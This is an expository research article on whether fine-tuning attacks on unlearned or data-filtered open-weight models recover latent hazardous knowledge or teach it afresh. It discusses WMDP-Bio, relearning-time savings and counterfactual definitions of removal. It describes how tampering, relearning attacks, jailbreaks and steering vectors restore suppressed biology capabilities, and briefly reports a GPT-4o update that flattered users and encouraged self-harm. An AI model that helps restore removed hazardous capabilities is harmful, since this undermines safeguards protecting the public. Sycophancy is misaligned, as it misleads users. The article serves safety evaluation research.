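# Telling recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge when a model is fine-tuned on hazardous text

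## Background: fine-tuning attacks and the two explanations of their success

In a fine-tuning attack, someone further trains a released language model to restore knowledge or behaviour that the developer tried to remove. Such attacks often succeed. A model that did little better than chance on questions about hazardous biology may answer most of them correctly after a short run of training on biology text. There are two main explanations. One is recovery, in which the knowledge was latent, meaning that it was still in the weights but the model didn't use it to answer ordinary questions, and the extra training made it accessible again. The other is fresh learning, in which the knowledge was missing and the model acquired it from the attacker's text. Finding out what a safeguard achieved requires telling recovery from fresh learning, which test scores alone are not enough to do.

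### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. It does this through many steps of simple arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, usually billions of them, are called weights. Whatever the model can do without looking something up depends on the weights, and there is no separate list of facts from which a developer could delete an entry.

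Pretraining sets a model's weights, which start out random. The model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the prediction error, called the loss. Even the small models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), with 6.9 billion weights, were trained on 550 billion tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models pick up most of their core knowledge during pretraining. Fine-tuning repeats this procedure from the pretrained weights, on a much smaller body of text chosen for a purpose. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the computation further by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small set of added ones.

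An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. Anyone with the weights, some text and a suitable computer can fine-tune the model, and the developer can't stop them or recall the weights. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. OpenAI replaced an April 2025 update of GPT-4o with an earlier version on its own servers after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. They add that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to increase the amount an attack requires.

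Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and found at least one highly effective attack on every model. However, they measured whether the models refused harmful requests. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge, so when fine-tuning removes the refusal, it is usually clear where the answers came from. It is less clear when a developer has tried to make the model ignorant of the hazardous subject.

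### Two ways to make a model lack knowledge

Data filtering removes chosen documents from the training data before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues listed 6,178 technical terms and, in their stricter version, dropped every document that contained two or more of them, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their milder version used the same rule for most of the training, but in the last stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay in. The filtered models withstood far longer fine-tuning attacks than models with safeguards added after training. But a developer who discovers a gap in the filter at the end of a long training run may have to start the run again.

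Unlearning changes a model's weights so that the model no longer shows, or no longer holds, a chosen part of its existing knowledge. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data whose influence should stay. For hazardous knowledge, both sets are in practice samples, because nobody can list every document from which a model learned virology. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, used a collection of relevant biology papers as the forget set and ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set.

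Four unlearning methods come up repeatedly in this literature. Gradient ascent runs training backwards: it changes the weights so as to raise the loss on the forget set. Nothing in it protects the rest of the model, and Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, list catastrophic collapse among its drawbacks. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write the quantity to minimise as

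Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain)

where the number α sets how strongly the method protects the retain set. With α at zero, what remains is gradient ascent.

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as text passes through its layers. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, forget-set text produces large activations along a fixed random direction, while retain-set text produces nearly the same activations as before. Later layers then receive little usable information when the text is about the forbidden subject.

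Circuit breaking also scrambles activations. It trains low-rank adapters at several layers to push activations on harmful text at right angles to the original model's, while keeping activations on benign text close to the original model's.

None of these objectives requires removing the information from the weights. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict certain text badly, and RMU and circuit breaking train it to have different activations on that text. A small change that blocks access to a fact can satisfy these objectives as well as erasing the fact would. Barez and colleagues think this is what typically happens, with unlearning by fine-tuning mostly masking capabilities and leaving the underlying patterns largely untouched.

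### WMDP-Bio

Most of the experiments on hazardous knowledge use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a public set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues built with academics and technical consultants. The biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. The questions serve as a proxy by covering material close to hazardous knowledge or leading up to it, and experts removed anything they judged sensitive. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, its WMDP-Bio score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

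A model can score well above the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. Three large models that saw the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. A score well above chance is therefore weak evidence of biological knowledge unless the experimenters have controlled for such shortcuts, for instance by removing questions that a model can answer from the options alone.

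### Three models with the same scores

*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a typical attack. Unlearning by gradient ascent had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.8% to 38.9%. The attack fine-tuned the unlearned model with low-rank adapters on 100 samples from the benchmark. The score rose to 61.0% after 25 steps and to 64.5%, nearly its original level, after 100.

A natural explanation of this result is that fine-tuning recovered knowledge the model still had. More generally, safeguards may fail because they obscure harmful capabilities and leave the underlying information in place, which Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give as one proposed explanation in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) ask of every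 such result whether the answers reflect a failure to unlearn or new information introduced by the attack. In the Qwen case, the small amount of data favours recovery, since 100 questions can hardly contain the answers to more than a thousand others. That argument does not apply when the attack uses a larger body of text.

An invented example shows the difficulty in its pure form. Three open-weight models each score 27% on WMDP-Bio. An attacker fine-tunes all three on the same large collection of biology papers, for the same number of steps, and each then scores 58%. The histories of the models differ:

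| Invented model | What the developer did | State before the attack | What the attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Unlearning that only blocked access | The facts were still in the weights | Made them accessible again |
| Lost | Unlearning that worked | The facts had gone from the weights | Taught them afresh |
| Never had | Data filtering | The facts had never been there | Taught them for the first time |

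Correcting for guessing does not show whether the models recovered their knowledge or learned it from the papers. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, all three models went from knowing just under 3% of the answers (a score of 27%) to knowing 44% (a score of 58%). The 44% might even have come from both sources, since a model that recovered half of those answers and learned the other half from the papers would also score 58%.

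Knowing what the first two models scored before unlearning doesn't establish whether the knowledge was recovered or newly learned either. If they scored 60%, a return to about that level would suggest recovery, but a rich enough collection of papers might also teach a model that much.

### Why the answer matters

The most direct reason to tell recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge is that it shows whether the safeguard removed anything. Li and colleagues defend unlearning by arguing that an unlearned model stays safe even after a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards, because the hazardous knowledge is not there to extract. That argument holds for the models in the example that lost the facts or never had them, but it fails for the model that hid them, even though its test score before the attack was just as reassuring.

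What an attacker needs also depends on which explanation is correct. If the model learns the hazardous knowledge during fine-tuning, someone must first find text that contains it, and anyone who has that text could simply read it, though the model may still be of real help in explaining and combining the material. If the knowledge is already latent in the model, fine-tuning on a small amount of text may recover far more than the text contains.

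Latent knowledge may therefore be exposed to attacks that need no hazardous text. Deeb and Roger count jailbreaks and steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour) among these attacks, and distinguish them from attacks that teach the model the unlearned material again. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that attacks aimed at the biology knowledge of unlearned models also brought back some of their forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology text is a poor source of cybersecurity knowledge, so recovery is a more plausible explanation than new learning.

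The distinction matters less for some purposes. An attacker who already has a good collection of papers and only wants a model that answers at the 58% level gets one in all three cases. Deeb and Roger also concede that removal is a stronger property than safety strictly needs, since making information hard enough to reach might be sufficient. But they worry that it is difficult to check how hard the information is to reach, and that people tend to overestimate this difficulty.

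### Two other explanations for a rise in the score

A WMDP-Bio score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with recovering or newly learning the target knowledge, such as the model learning the format of the test. Li and colleagues scored models by which of the letters A, B, C and D received the highest probability, and a model can have the relevant knowledge but be bad at choosing the matching letter. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions gives it practice at this, and perhaps at shortcuts such as favouring long answers. To measure this effect in their own models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had been through their biology filter. Both gained about two percentage points on a version of WMDP-Bio without the easily guessed questions. The gain was small, but both models had already seen many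 multiple-choice questions in training, and a model that hadn't might gain more.

The remaining explanation is that the attack repaired general damage. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B. Four of them, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, reduced accuracy on the target questions to chance but also badly damaged the model's general ability. Gradient ascent raised the model's perplexity on encyclopedia text, a measure of how poorly it predicts the text, roughly a thousandfold. A model this damaged fails biology questions because it fails at nearly every task. If fine-tuning then restores some of its command of language, its biology score can rise too, and an experimenter who looks only at WMDP-Bio may mistake this general repair for the return of hazardous knowledge.

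Damage can also mislead in the opposite direction. When Ataee and Triantafillou ran a short relearning attack on their models, the RMU model regained about 27 percentage points on the target questions. The three collapsed models for which they report figures regained at most about one point. Ataee and Triantafillou attribute these small gains to the collapse, so a low score after an attack may mean only that the model was too broken for a short attack to repair.

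## What it means for knowledge to be latent, removed or never learned

Whether unlearning has removed a fact from a model depends on how removal is defined, because nobody can simply look the fact up in the weights. Researchers use at least three definitions. The counterfactual definition compares the weights with those the model would have had if the fact had been different. The behavioural definition depends on whether anyone can get the answer out of the model, and the historical definition on whether the model ever saw the data. There is no consensus on which to use, and *Beyond Questions* (2026) describes its own behavioural definition of what a model knows as one of several possible choices. The three definitions often give the same answer, but they differ in many cases involving hazardous knowledge.

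### The counterfactual definition

Deeb and Roger begin with a question that has two plausible answers: does the World Health Organization (WHO) date from 1948 or from 1949? The correct year is 1948. Suppose that history had gone the other way and every document gave 1949. Training on those documents would have produced slightly different weights. Unlearning removes the fact if it wipes out that difference. The weights may still vary by chance from one training run to the next, but not in any way that depends on the founding year. If Y is the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, the condition is

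I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(U(θ); Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | U(θ))

H(Y) is how uncertain someone is about the answer before studying the weights, and H(Y | U(θ)) is how uncertain they are afterward. With two equally likely answers, H(Y) is one bit.

Suppose a referee tosses a coin to decide whether the training documents give 1948 or 1949, trains a model on them and applies the unlearning method. An observer with unlimited skill and computing power then receives the weights and has to name the year. If the observer can do no better than a coin toss, the mutual information is zero and the fact is gone. If the observer is always right, the mutual information is one bit and unlearning removed nothing, even if the model never gives the right year. An observer who always ends up 75% sure of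 the year has gained about 0.19 bits, and one who always ends up 90% sure has gained about 0.53.

The observer may use any method at all, which makes this a demanding standard. Rosati and colleagues describe a toy model with a single weight. It trains once on an example labelled either +1 or −1, and then on many examples labelled zero. Each later step shrinks the weight by a fixed proportion but never changes its sign. If every step has a size of 10%, then after 100 of the later steps the weight is about 0.0000027 or −0.0000027, and the model's prediction is practically zero either way. But the sign still gives away the original label, so the mutual information is as high as ever. (Rounding the weight could change that.)

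Mutual information is also a property of the whole game, not of any one set of weights, as Rosati and colleagues point out for a closely related quantity. A released model comes from a single history, in which the answer was 1948, so nobody can compute mutual information from its weights alone. It has to be estimated indirectly. Deeb and Roger do this by fine-tuning the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. They treat high accuracy on the facts used for testing as proof that the information is still there, but accuracy near chance only as a sign that it is probably gone.

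Under this definition, knowledge is latent if the weights still depend on the answer although the model's ordinary responses don't show it. It is removed if the weights depended on the answer after training but no longer do after unlearning. It was never learned if the weights never depended on the answer. Removed and never-learned knowledge differ only in the model's history, because in both cases the weights carry no information about that answer. An experiment can therefore use a model that never saw the data in place of a successfully unlearned one.

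### Definitions by behaviour and by history

Under a behavioural definition, knowledge is gone if no prompt and no light training brings the answer out. This is closer to what an attacker cares about, but the definition must limit the text and training allowed, because any model can learn the answer with enough of both. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks forms of unlearning by how much knowledge survives. In the weakest form, the model only stops giving the information under standard prompts, which protects against outsiders who can only send ordinary prompts. In intermediate forms, the knowledge is weaker but partly recoverable. In the strongest form, neither the outputs nor the internal representations contain the knowledge, and the protection holds even against someone with the weights. The survey considers achieving this in large models an open problem.

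*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a reason not to infer much from a model's outputs. It distinguishes the decoder, which turns the model's internal representations into words, from the backbone, which computes those representations. The decoder can become insensitive to an answer that the backbone still encodes, and changing only the decoder cannot remove what the backbone encodes.

The historical definition of unlearning comes from work on deleting people's data, and Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for it. Given a training set D and a forget set F inside it, unlearning succeeds if the resulting model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one trained from scratch on D without F. Because training is partly random, the definition compares the distributions of models that the two procedures could produce. A model trained on filtered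 data automatically meets this condition for the documents the filter removed. For hazardous knowledge, F is usually unknown, and Yoon and colleagues conclude that tests on WMDP measure how well a capability is suppressed, not unlearning in their sense.

The historical definition concerns documents, while the counterfactual one concerns an answer, and the two can give very different results. Rosati and colleagues show that if the harmful and safe documents were drawn independently, complete filtering leaves zero mutual information between the weights and the excluded sample of documents. They add that safe data may still support the harmful task. A filtered model can therefore contain no information about which documents the developer left out but still contain a good deal about the questions those documents answer.

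### Cases in which the definitions disagree

| Case | Do the weights depend on the answer? | Can someone get the answer out? | Did the model see the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact follows from permitted documents | Yes, if the model picked up the evidence | Yes, if the model draws the inference | No |
| The fact is easy to guess | Barely | Yes | No |
| The filter missed a document | Yes, if the model learned from it | Often | Yes, though the developer thinks not |
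| The weights encode the fact partially | To a degree | Not reliably | Yes |

Inference is the hardest case for data filtering. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. If one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model may work out where Carlos will be on Thursday, though neither document says so. They call this latent information. The term covers anything a model can derive without having read it, including things it would tell any user, so it differs from latent knowledge that ordinary answers don't reveal.

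*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models draw such inferences from training data alone. The experimenters gave five well-known cities meaningless names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements for each, giving its distance or direction from known places at least 2,000 km away. No statement identified the city. Afterwards the model could often name the country City 50337 was in and a food people eat there, with none of the training statements in the prompt. The models made such inferences in all five of the study's tasks, but unevenly. GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4 where the experimenters compared them, and it failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in one task. Training data would rarely contain thousands of neat clues to a censored biological fact, so the experiment shows that models can infer facts this way, but not how often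 they would infer hazardous ones.

By the historical definition, the model was never trained on the fact that City 50337 is Paris. By the counterfactual definition, the fact is in the weights, because the distances would have been different if the city had been Tokyo. That conclusion depends on letting the distances change along with the answer. If the answer changed but every permitted document stayed fixed, the weights would be the same and would contain no information about the answer. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by choosing facts that nobody could realistically work out from the rest of the training data. A developer who wants to keep a model ignorant of a hazardous subject cannot choose the facts this way.

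Guessing creates a different difficulty, because mutual information can never exceed the initial uncertainty. If general knowledge already makes one answer 99% likely, that uncertainty is only about 0.08 bits, so the information in the weights must be close to zero even if the model gets the question right every time. Deeb and Roger therefore restrict their definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess. For example, general knowledge rules out that the WHO was founded a million years ago, but it doesn't help in choosing between 1948 and 1949. Many test questions don't meet this restriction, including those in WMDP-Bio that a model can answer by picking the longest option. Guesses can also be right by luck. Bogen and colleagues note that a model might generate a particular phone number after its developer has removed every document containing it, just because it has learned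 what phone numbers look like.

If a filter misses a document, the developer will be wrong about what the model was trained on. A keyword filter, for example, will miss a text that describes a hazardous fact without using the keywords. Bogen and colleagues found a similar problem with images in CommonCanvas, an image generator whose training data had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. The data did include people's own photographs with the character in them, and the model can still draw him. Yoon and colleagues would not count this as a failure, because a model trained without the forget set could answer from a duplicate or paraphrase elsewhere in the permitted data, and a correctly unlearned model should do the same. That standard is reasonable for a request to delete particular documents, but it does little to reassure someone worried about what the model can tell people.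 Missed documents also matter for experiments, since a filtered model that learned from them may recover that knowledge during an attack while the experimenter records it as newly learned.

The last case is partial encoding. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a model knows a fact by pairing correct answers with plausible wrong ones and calculating the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can be external, based on the probabilities the model assigns to words, or internal, based on a simple classifier trained to judge from the model's activations whether an answer is correct. The study used about 1,700 questions on subjects such as who wrote a book or married whom, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Across three open-weight models, the internal score showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best external one, though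 the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These were ordinary models that nobody had put through unlearning, yet they encoded more than they produced, so even a thousand failed attempts to get an answer do not establish that the weights lack it. But recognising a correct answer among wrong ones is easier than recalling it, and someone who needs the answer may have no list of candidates to choose from. A single label such as "latent" or "removed" leaves out most of what matters about a fact that a model encodes but does not produce. It is better described by a degree, measured in bits or in the share of pairs ranked correctly.

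### Eliciting a capability and creating one

Researchers who study how fine-tuning improves models in general make a similar distinction between eliciting a capability that the model already had and creating a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) bases this distinction on accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce with a limited budget. The budget is needed because a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so without a limit nearly every behaviour would count as possible. Training is elicitation if it only changes how likely the accessible behaviours are, and creation if it changes which behaviours are accessible.

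A model's behaviours can be sorted by how hard they are to reach. The model produces some of them reliably under ordinary sampling. Others are rare and appear only when someone samples many times. Some require a series of unlikely intermediate steps, so the model seldom reaches them without a search procedure or outside tools. The rest are out of reach until the model gets new information.

Rare behaviours are the easiest to misjudge. Li and Liu show that if training rewards some responses but keeps the model close to its original state, the best it can do is to reweight the original probabilities:

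new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

where a larger β holds the model closer to the original. Suppose that a correct response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a common wrong one has 1 in 2. The correct response overtakes the wrong one once its advantage in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of 500, which is about 6.2. Past that point a test score can jump from near zero to near the maximum, although the model could already produce every response involved. Li and Liu conclude that a gain in performance is not enough to show that training created anything. For a fine-tuning attack, this means that even a very large rise in the score is compatible with recovery.

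Their suggested evidence for elicitation is that the original model sometimes produces the behaviour given enough samples. This test works well for a long proof or a working program, which a model is very unlikely to produce by accident, but badly for single facts. A model that picks letters at random gets a quarter of four-option questions right, and one that names years at random will sometimes say 1948. The test can also mistake elicitation for creation. With a budget of 1,000 samples, it would count the answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced as inaccessible before training, even though the activations already favoured them. One could extend the budget to include some fine-tuning, but the result would then depend on how much fine-tuning one allows.

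Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish eliciting a capability that a model already has from teaching it a new one. They stress that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical before training, and that performance can improve with more data in both cases. Elicitation can need very little data. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", for "2 × 2" or for "a simple addition problem", and a single example shows the model which kind of answer is wanted. The example picks out one of several things the model can already do, without teaching it arithmetic. They propose to separate eliciting from teaching by counting the bits that a model absorbs from its training data.

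The distinction between eliciting and creating is less clear for skills than for facts, partly because a skill has no single answer that could have been different. The WHO could have been founded in 1949, but it is unclear what the equivalent change would be for the ability to write code. Deeb and Roger accept that their method does not cover skills, and they removed the skill-based questions from WMDP before using it.

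Skills are also made of parts. Barez and colleagues say that knowledge is typically localised, while capabilities emerge from many pieces of knowledge working together and are spread more widely through the weights. They warn that a model may rebuild an unlearned capability from harmless knowledge it was allowed to keep, for instance by combining basic programming concepts into a security exploit. Donoway and colleagues first taught a model part of what a task required, such as multiplication in ordinary notation. Learning the full task then took roughly 10 to 100 times less information, and looked like elicitation when it had previously looked like teaching.

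A model that can multiply and subtract but has lost the procedure for long division might regain the skill from one worked example. Most of what it then uses was already in its weights, and the example supplied the rest. Recovery and new learning both contributed, so we can ask how much each contributed, but not which one explains the result. The same is true of much of what people fear from hazardous knowledge, such as planning a procedure or finding out why one failed, because these skills are more like long division than like a single fact such as a founding year.

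### From "it came back" to "it was never removed"

People often infer from a successful fine-tuning attack that unlearning left the knowledge in place. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Before unlearning, the model answered the test questions well.
2. After unlearning, it answered them badly.
3. After fine-tuning on some text, it answered them well again.
4. A model without the knowledge would not have answered them well after the same fine-tuning.
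5. So the unlearned model still had the knowledge, and unlearning had not removed it.

An experimenter can check the first three statements by measurement, apart from problems such as guessable questions or general damage to the model. Statement 4 concerns a model that most experiments do not include. People tend to leave it unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. In the earlier invented example, the filtered model gained as much from the biology papers as the two unlearned models did. Statement 4 is therefore false there, and an unlearned model's gain is no evidence that it had kept any of the knowledge.

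Deeb and Roger similarly criticize earlier studies that measured how quickly a model relearns, because without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a given number of steps means the knowledge was hidden or absent. Yoon and colleagues treat the return of forgotten material as a sign of lingering influence only if a model trained without the forget set does not respond the same way.

The attack text alone can support statement 4 if it plainly lacks the answers and offers no way to work them out. Otherwise, someone has to test the statement. Deeb and Roger did this with made-up birthdays. They fine-tuned a model that had never seen any of them on most of the set, then asked about the rest. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Training on some of these birthdays therefore teaches a model very little about the others, so a much larger rise in an unlearned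 model's accuracy would need another explanation.

Statement 4 can also be partly true. Suppose the model without the knowledge reaches 50% after the attack and the unlearned model reaches 58%. Fresh learning could then account for most of the unlearned model's rise, leaving only the last eight points as possible evidence of recovery. That difference might also have another cause, such as the unlearned model being better at learning from scientific text in general.

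## What relearning speed shows and what it leaves open

The oldest test for surviving memory already includes a comparison with a learner who lacks the knowledge. Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, wanted to measure memories too weak for a person to recall. Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), proposed relearning the material and comparing the work this took with the work needed when no trace of it exists. The result is the savings score:

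savings = (original learning time − relearning time) / original learning time

Murre and Dros (2015) give an example in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. If someone needs 25 repetitions to learn a list and 20 to relearn it a day later, the savings are 5/25, or 20%. Savings are zero if relearning takes as long as learning did, and 100% if the person still knows the whole list.

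Ebbinghaus tested only himself. He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, then relearned them 20 minutes to 31 days later. Relearning saved him about half the original work after an hour, about a third after a day, and still about a fifth after a month. Murre and Dros found a similar curve when Dros spent 70 hours repeating the experiment on himself.

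The baseline is the time the same person took to learn the row by the same method before knowing it. Because the row consists of nonsense syllables, it is unlikely that much of it was familiar beforehand. But Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, note that people get better at learning syllables with practice, so they may relearn a row faster without remembering any of it. Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before the experiment to limit this effect.

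The size of the score is also hard to interpret unless the rate of learning is steady. Murre and Chessa show that if memory strength grows in proportion to study time, the savings equal the share of the memory that remains. Suppose instead that the first half of the strength takes 10 minutes to build and the second half takes 30. Someone who has kept half the strength then needs 30 of the original 40 minutes to relearn the rest, so the savings are 25% even though half the memory remains.

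### From savings to relearning time

Neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. According to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton, 2021), Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) were the first to measure it by how quickly a network relearns the lost material. The forgetting looked less severe by that measure than by the accuracy the network retained on that material.

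Ashley and colleagues compared retained accuracy with relearning speed. They trained small networks to tell apart two classes of images, then two other classes, and then the first two again. Each phase ended when the network had kept its accuracy at 90% for five steps in a row. They repeated this with four optimizers, the rules that turn errors into changes in the weights. On handwritten digits, the optimizer RMSProp preserved by far the most accuracy on the first task, but plain gradient descent sped up relearning the most. On images of clothing, accuracy on the first task fell below 0.1% with every optimizer, but the optimizers differed in relearning much as they had on the digits. Accuracy and relearning speed evidently measure different things, and Ashley and colleagues recommend reporting both.

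Unlearning researchers adopted a simpler version of the test. They measure relearning time, the number of fine-tuning steps, examples or tokens a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance on the unlearned material. Deeb and Roger trace this method to two 2020 papers by Golatkar and colleagues, and to later work by Tarun and colleagues and by Lynch and colleagues. If the model regains its accuracy after a few steps, researchers usually conclude that the knowledge was still there.

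This version leaves out the original learning time. Ashley and colleagues could compare the third phase of training with the first because the network had learned the same task in the same way both times. A language model learns a fact during pretraining, among billions of tokens about other subjects, and nobody records how many steps that takes. Even if someone did, the number would not be comparable with the number of steps needed when fine-tuning on a small set of relevant text.

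### The same 200 steps under two baselines

If the original learning time is unknown, the experimenter needs to know how long a model that lacks the knowledge would take to learn it. That model could be one retrained from scratch without the forget set, or another control that was never trained on it.

Suppose two laboratories each fine-tune an unlearned model, and both models reach 55% on a biology test after 200 steps. In the first laboratory, a never-trained control needs 1,000 steps on the same text to reach that score. If the control's time stands in for the original learning time, the savings are (1,000 − 200)/1,000, or 80%, which is good evidence that the unlearned model had kept much of the knowledge. In the second laboratory, the text is clearer and the control also needs only 200 steps. The savings are zero, so the unlearned model's speed is no evidence that it had kept anything.

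Zero savings don't prove that the knowledge is gone either. Deeb and Roger point out that some defences aim to make fine-tuning slower or harder. If such a defence made training five times slower, the unlearned model in the first laboratory would need 1,000 steps, the same as the control, even if it had lost no knowledge. Giving the control the same defence would make the comparison fairer, but rewriting a model's weights can also change how fast it learns without changing any of its answers.

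Relearning time can also be used, without a control, to measure whether someone can make the model useful again at the unlearned task with little effort, which is how Deeb and Roger describe it.

### How the count depends on the experiment

Even with a control, the savings (the share of the control's training steps that the unlearned model avoids) depend on the accuracy threshold the experimenter chooses. Suppose the unlearned model reaches 40% accuracy after 20 steps and 60% after 800, while the control needs 120 and 900 steps. The unlearned model is 100 steps ahead at both thresholds, but the savings are 83% at the lower one and 11% at the higher one. Relearning time also depends on the learning rate and the data. A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step, and the model learns more per step from text that states the answers plainly than from text that mentions them in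 passing. A relearning time is therefore hard to interpret without the threshold, the learning rate and the data.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured savings against a closely matched control. In one condition, a language model with 1.5 billion weights learned an invented fact, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. In the control condition, both names appeared equally often but never together. The model learned a registry code for Myrorak and learned that zoridium was the element of something else. In a third condition, it learned a wrong element for Myrorak. The model then trained on about 3,000 other facts, which made it partly forget the first ones. Finally, Zhou taught it the correct fact, which it had already learned only in the first condition.

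In all three training runs, the model relearned facts faster than it learned the matched control facts. Having learned a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage over the control, so practice with that kind of question probably doesn't explain the result. But the advantage was small. The model needed just under four updates to learn facts it had never seen, and earlier learning saved about 0.7 of an update, or 18%. This percentage is less certain than the basic finding because the never-seen facts were a separate set, and it applies only to one threshold and one learning rate. The advantage was largest after about two updates and had nearly vanished by the sixteenth.

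The previously learned facts returned within a few updates, but comparison with the never-seen facts shows that most of that speed had nothing to do with memory. Without this comparison, the quick return might have been taken as strong evidence of surviving knowledge. Facts from pretraining, which may have appeared in hundreds of training documents, could leave a larger trace than these invented ones.

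The forgetting in this experiment was incomplete, so the model still somewhat favoured the learned answers before relearning began. The relearning advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for this. Zhou also tried to force deeper forgetting by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate. This brought the learned and control facts close together, but only by reducing both to chance and ruining the model's ability to predict text. Zhou excluded this attempt because savings in a broken model would mean nothing.

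### Partly known medical terms

Another approach is to compare facts that one model has learned to different degrees. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, did this with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of signs and symptoms. Each term has a code, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia (poor coordination). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 800 terms and their codes for 20 epochs (passes through the data), with five phrasings of each question. After every epoch, they checked which codes the model gave correctly.

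Before fine-tuning, they also asked the model for each code 50 times with random sampling, and counted a term as partly known if at least one answer was right. A lucky guess is much less likely among nearly 19,000 concepts than on a four-option question. When the model always gave its most probable answer, it got only 22 of the 800 codes right.

The model learned the partly known terms after 2.9 epochs on average, and the others after 11.4. By the end it had learned about 98% of the partly known terms and about 70% of the rest. Among the partly known terms, those the model got right in at least 10% of the samples took 1.0 epoch on average, and the others took 3.4. Common terms might be both better known and easier to learn, so Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi adjusted for how often the terms and codes appear in medical articles and how many diseases experts have linked to them. After this adjustment,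 a partly known term was still roughly 2.7 times as likely as one of the other terms to be learned next at any given point in training.

The averages differ greatly, but how fast the model learned a single term doesn't show whether that term was partly known. The overall results imply that only about 60 of the 800 terms were partly known. Around the fourth epoch, the model was learning almost 10% of the other terms per epoch, or about 70 terms. That is more than all the partly known terms, so a term learned in that epoch was probably not one of them.

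The experiment has other limits as a guide to unlearning. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured which terms the model partly knew rather than assigning that knowledge at random, so some other property of those terms may have helped the model learn them. Fifty samples may miss knowledge the model has, as even 1,000 did in the study by Gekhman and colleagues. All the results come from a single training setup in which only the number of epochs varied.

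A second part of the study used the Gene Ontology, a similar vocabulary for genes and their products. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi fine-tuned the model on 400 terms and tested it on others whose codes it had not seen in fine-tuning. Of the 379 unseen codes it had got wrong at first, it gave 22 correctly at some point during training. Those 22 were concentrated among terms the model already partly knew.

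### Measuring how much the training had to supply

The number of training steps is a poor measure of how much information an attack contributes, since one step may supply a great deal or almost none. The excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues, from January 2026, measures this contribution more directly, in bits. It is the amount of information that a model absorbs from its training examples and can use on new examples of the same kind.

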